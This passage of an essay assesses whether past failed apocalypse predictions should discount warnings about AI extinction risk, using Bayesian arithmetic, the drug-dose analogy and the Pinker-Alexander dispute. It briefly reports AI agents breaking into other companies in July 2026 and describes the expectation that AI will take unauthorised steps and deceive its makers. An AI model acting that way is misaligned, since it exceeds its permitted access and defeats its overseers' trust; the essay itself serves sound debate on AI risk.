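2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two. This takes weaker assumptions, which the careful ones state openly.
3. Journalists, activists and novelists spread the picture and leave out the assumptions.
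4. After twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

Landau-Taylor thinks warnings about AI fit the pattern. He cites a long analysis of when AI would transform the world, published in 2020 by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She based it on a path she admitted was "relatively unrealistic", because that path was simpler to analyse. He also cites the clarification that the *AI 2027* team added about its title, and remarks that people who hedge in this way are "never publicly proven wrong". He gives no weight to surveys of researchers, because he doubts that many guesses about superintelligence are any better than one.

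Some mistaken predictions came from eminent people. Mueller quotes H. G. Wells, who wrote soon after the Second World War that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand", and the American ambassador Joseph Grew, who thought war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world. Predicted dates also moved later. The writer in The American Conservative remembers hearing twenty years ago that climate change would wipe people out in ten years, and ten years ago that it would take twenty.

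Critics say the AI safety community has done no better. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the community's forecasts "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock's complaint is largely about politics. He thinks the forecasters expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments, and never considered what the American government would do with a technology they had described as decisive. That is a fair criticism of their political judgement, but they could still be right about AI itself.

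Landau-Taylor's best argument is that since the world wars people have wanted stories in which technology destroys us, so such stories spread whether or not the evidence is good. If people would be frightened either way, their fear is not evidence that the danger is real. Landau-Taylor accepts that it is not evidence against the danger either, and says each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. He also thinks technology's destructive power grows over time.

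The number of past failures is weaker evidence against the present warning than it seems. Landau-Taylor's history contains about five popular apocalypses, none of which has happened. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, for someone who starts with no idea how often such predictions come true, the chance that the next one will is (hits + 1) / (predictions + 2). With no hits in five, that is one in seven, or about 14 per cent, which is in the same range as the estimates that alarmed people in September 2026. Someone who starts out believing that civilisation is very hard to destroy will get a much lower figure, but mostly because of that belief rather than the five failures.

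### Which alarms were false

A warning that people acted on is a poor example of a false alarm, because nobody can know how bad things would have become if they hadn't. Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failed apocalypses, but he also explains that engineers developed air scrubbers, better landfills and cleaner incinerators, and that most wealthy countries made industry adopt such improvements in the 1970s. Manufacturers also replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Food and metals are better examples for the sceptics, because both became more abundant without anyone limiting growth as those who predicted shortages had advised.

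Other warnings were partly right. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister in Mueller's list, was not in that office in 1932 when he told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. War came seven years later, and bombers burned whole cities, but European civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the seventeenth-century Thirty Years' War, and that tanks, aircraft and other new weapons caused fewer than a tenth of the deaths. People who expect AI to kill everyone could be partly right in the same way, if it does terrible damage but humanity survives.

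The false alarm that people most often hold against the AI industry is GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published only a small version, saying it was worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Later models were far more capable, and the caution came to look silly. But OpenAI had said that it was unsure whether GPT-2 would do harm and wanted time to find out. It had not claimed that the model could threaten humanity. The episode is some evidence that the company overrated the harm a weak model could do, but it is almost no evidence about superintelligence.

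Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, criticised arguments from such cases in a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten. Someone had noted that people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, and suggested that AI would be safe too. Alexander compared this to arguing that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. He argued that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew. People have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and many died as a result. A sceptic who used the past as a guide would have to show that false panics outnumber ignored dangers, and Alexander thought that nobody had done this and perhaps nobody could.

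Even coffee is a doubtful example of a false alarm. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did use them to organise before the English revolution of 1688 and the French revolution of 1789. "The Doomers Were Right", a 2025 essay, argued more generally that some predictions people now mock came true. Commenters objected that its examples were cherry-picked, the same fault Alexander had found in the sceptics.

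Alexander found the same kind of argument on his own side. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had enjoyed the story as a lesson in humility, then realised that it has the same form as the coffee story. Experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

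### What a quiet date is worth

A dated forecast by a particular person is a better test than a list of old panics, because Bayes' rule shows how much a miss should count. The rule multiplies the odds between two forecasters by the ratio of the chances they gave to what happened. Suppose a reader thinks two forecasters equally likely to be right. The first gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster by a certain date, and the second gives 2 per cent. The date passes without disaster, an outcome to which the first gave a 50 per cent chance and the second 98 per cent. The odds between them become 50 to 98, so the reader's confidence in the first should fall from 50 per cent to about 34. If the first had given disaster a 10 per cent chance, the odds would be 90 to 98, and confidence would fall only to about 48 per cent.

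The table extends this to three periods in a row, assuming that both forecasters give the same figure each time.

| Chance of disaster the first forecaster gave for each period | Confidence in that forecaster after one quiet period | After three quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | less than 0.001% |
| 50% | 34% | 12% |
| 10% | 48% | 44% |

A forecaster who is nearly certain of disaster should therefore lose almost all credibility the first time it fails to happen, which is why Garfinkel's complaint about Yudkowsky's early confidence had some merit. Someone who says 10 per cent can stay credible for much longer. If the 10 per cent is for each decade, about eight quiet decades would have to pass before a reader thought the forecaster with the lower estimate twice as likely to be right.

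Sceptics can reasonably find it exasperating that a quiet decade counts so little against a warning. Someone who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction in that decade can claim afterwards to have been 90 per cent right, but by the same measure someone who said 2 per cent was 98 per cent right. The higher forecast should still lose only a little credibility, because both people expected the decade to pass without extinction. They disagree mainly about how much effort the danger deserves, and a quiet decade can do little to resolve that. A reader who gave the two forecasts equal weight would have put the risk at 6 per cent for the first decade and should put it at 5.8 per cent for the next.

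All this takes the forecasters' numbers at face value, and Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not. If two people announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. Unlike most probabilities that officials use, estimates of extinction by AI do not come from a tested method, so a precise figure gives authority to what may be only a feeling. Governments also owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they limit.

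The objection is a strong reason not to quote 10 per cent as if it were a measurement. It applies equally to 0.01 per cent, which has no tested method behind it either. A government that ignores all such estimates still has to decide how much to spend on the danger, and will be acting on somebody's unstated guess.

### Warnings that have to come early

It can be sensible to repeat a warning even when no harm has followed so far. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and then 500 milligrams. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

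Suppose the doctor begins with five equally likely possibilities: the drug first becomes lethal at 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 milligrams, or it is harmless at all of these doses. The chance that the first dose kills is 20 per cent. After three safe doses only two possibilities remain, so she should think it 50 per cent likely that the drug is harmless and 50 per cent likely that the next dose will kill. The patient is right that the drug is now more likely to be harmless, but the next dose is also more dangerous than the first one seemed.

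Alexander contrasts the doctor with a character he calls Penny Panic, who declares before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. She deserves less trust each time they win and democracy survives. There is no reason to expect the risk she warns about to rise from one election to the next, whereas the risk from a drug rises with the dose. He thinks AI resembles the drug because it keeps getting more powerful. He writes that it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists.

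The hacking came long before 2500, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. But the comparison with the drug assumes that AI has a threshold beyond which it would kill everyone, and sceptics dispute this. Every drug is lethal at some dose, so the doctor knows that a threshold exists. AI may be certain to become dangerous without ever becoming able or inclined to kill everyone. Cars, for example, are more dangerous the faster they go, but no car has a speed at which it threatens the human species.

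A reader of Astral Codex Ten pressed him on a related point, asking how a person who wrongly believes that something is inevitable could ever discover the mistake. Another reader answered with the example of someone who is 99 per cent sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks every day equally likely. One quiet day should hardly affect her confidence, which should stay high for most of the period and fall sharply only near the end. After 990 quiet days, she should think it only about as likely as not that the event will happen at all.

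That works because she set a limit of 1,000 days. Undated warnings about AI have no such limit. To set one, the people who give them would have to choose whether to count years, computing power or the amount of training data, since the danger might depend on any of these. They could at least say in advance which achievements, reached without serious harm, would make them less afraid.

One commenter thought that each safe step in AI development can also make the next one safer, because many people who have practised defending themselves with slightly weaker systems may be able to stop a stronger one. Another replied that the gap between generations might be too large for practice to help, and that the defenders' own systems might not be trustworthy. Who is right depends largely on how gradually AI capabilities increase.

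### Whether our own time can be special

The essayist Freddie deBoer, quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, argues that a 100-year life is very unlikely to include the most important period in history. His argument doesn't depend on past predictions having failed. Humans have existed for about 250,000 years and, with luck, will last at least another 50,000, so one life covers a tiny part of that span. DeBoer put the share at 0.33 per cent, but 100 divided by 300,000 is 0.033 per cent, a tenth of his figure, which strengthens his case. He added that people have every psychological reason to overestimate the importance of their own time.

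Alexander replied that this calculation is right only for events that are equally likely in any year, such as asteroid strikes. If every person is equally likely to write the greatest play, the number of people matters more than the number of years, and about 7 per cent of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions depend on economic and technical progress, and by one measure about 20 per cent of all proportional economic growth has happened since deBoer was born. From figures like these, Alexander guessed a 15 per cent chance that the greatest technical advance so far would fall within one modern lifetime. Changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions have already happened twice, so he doubled this to about 30 per cent for another in a lifetime like ours.

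He also checked deBoer's principle against history. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, within deBoer's lifetime, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. On deBoer's reasoning that timing would be an astonishing coincidence, but anyone who knows that nuclear weapons are a recent invention would expect it.

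This is a good answer to the claim that our time is almost certainly ordinary. The 30 per cent figure is much less secure. Counting years, people or growth gives answers from 0.03 to 20 per cent, and Alexander chose the measure he thought suited inventions. A reader of deBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle* similarly objected to the 300,000 years, asking why the count should not begin with agriculture or the first primates. A revolution as large as the industrial one is also not the same as a catastrophe. Alexander put the chance of an apocalypse within a lifetime at only "maybe 7%", and said he was unsure of it.

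The same style of reasoning can even support a prediction of doom. If each of us is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of all human births, there is an even chance that we are in the second half, and that fewer people will follow us than have already lived. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected that we were not drawn at random from all of history, since a person with our parents could not have been born in the distant future. They also pointed out that counting years instead of births gives a very different date for the end. These objections apply to deBoer's version as well.

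Alexander's simplest reply is the best. Only about one person in 2,000 is born in Los Angeles, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should ignore that figure. Likewise, evidence about what AI systems can do should soon outweigh any calculation about typical centuries. DeBoer is still right that people like to think they live at a turning point, and that is a reason to examine such evidence with suspicion.

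deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, later proposed a stricter rule: he would believe extreme claims about AI when somebody could show him the effects now, and would ignore predictions. The rule protects him from hype, but nobody could use it to prevent a disaster, because the proof would arrive with the damage. His offer of a three-year bet is better than his rule, since to make it he had to predict something himself.

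### Disasters that leave no record

No living person can have seen a prediction of human extinction come true, which sets these predictions apart from others. A sceptic's observation that they have all failed would therefore be true in any world with people in it, however dangerous that world had been.

Suppose 100 planets like Earth reach the date in the earlier example. The first forecaster is right about 50 of them, where the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, and the second is right about the rest, where it is 2 per cent. On average, people survive on 25 of the dangerous planets and 49 of the safer ones. Historians on all 74 can truthfully write that no prediction of extinction has ever come true, even though about a third of those planets had faced a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

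Survival is still evidence that a planet is safe. Of the 74 inhabited planets, 25 are dangerous, or 34 per cent, which matches the figure from Bayes' rule. The failure of every past extinction prediction adds no further evidence, because every such prediction has also failed on the dangerous planets that are still inhabited. People can compare hits with misses for ordinary forecasts, such as those about recessions, but for extinction they can count only the misses.

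A better test is to look at events short of extinction, such as near misses, that people can survive and record. The world got through 1983 without a nuclear war, but Petrov's decision suggests that it was in more danger than that outcome implies. People can also check whether intermediate predictions come true. Those who expect AI to kill everyone also expect it to keep improving, to take unauthorised steps towards its goals, and to deceive its makers.

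Such predictions help us judge between the two sides only where the sides expected different things. The break-in of July 2026 should make us trust a sceptic a good deal less if he had said that AI would never manage to break into other companies' computers. But if he had always expected badly supervised software to do this, the break-in should not much change how likely we think he is to be right compared with his opponents.

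### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026 two well-known writers, Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker, argued about whose predictions had failed. Pinker had expressed doubts about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker (2026) recounts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander objected to some of his social-media posts and challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter on 26 September, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and set out his arguments in writing instead.

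One of Pinker's arguments was that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull people, clever people and finally an all-knowing machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment.

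Alexander answered with Pinker's own record. By his account, Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 Gary Marcus noticed that current models could not count the trophies on a table after someone added one to two others. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI systems could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

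Alexander clearly won this part of the argument. Both men had said what they expected before the better models existed, and his expectations proved right. He concluded only that progress will presumably level off one day, but that nobody has a good argument for why it would stop just short of human ability. Pinker's 2023 remark is harder to call wrong than the others, because AI could improve enormously without improving exponentially.

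Other sceptics have dismissed the warnings too early. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said the doomers' forecasts had been wrong, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said events had in effect disproved the idea of imminent AGI. Lovely reported their remarks in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene version of an article for MIT Technology Review. One disappointing product was weak evidence about a trend, and a year later OpenAI had released GPT-6.

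Alexander cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also recalled a spoof paper arguing that no machine could be larger than a person, because some people are tall and thin and others short and fat. A cruise ship is still larger than any of them. These arguments refute the idea that "more intelligent" has no meaning, but they do not answer Pinker's point about experiments or show that a more capable machine would want to harm anyone. None of the predictions Pinker got wrong was about whether a machine would want to do harm.

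Pinker's November essay examined the warnings from Alexander's side. It opened with the extinction scene in *AI 2027* and pointed out that the most likely year in the forecast was "about six weeks from now". Pinker acknowledged that the forecasters' medians were later. But that was the most likely year for AGI, and in the story people die in mid-2030, so a New Year without catastrophe would not refute any of it.

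Pinker's better point was that Alexander's own estimates have no dates. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. Pinker's doubts about what AI could do were specific enough for events to prove them wrong, but Alexander's estimates are not. He could fix this by saying how much of the risk he expects to fall before 2035.
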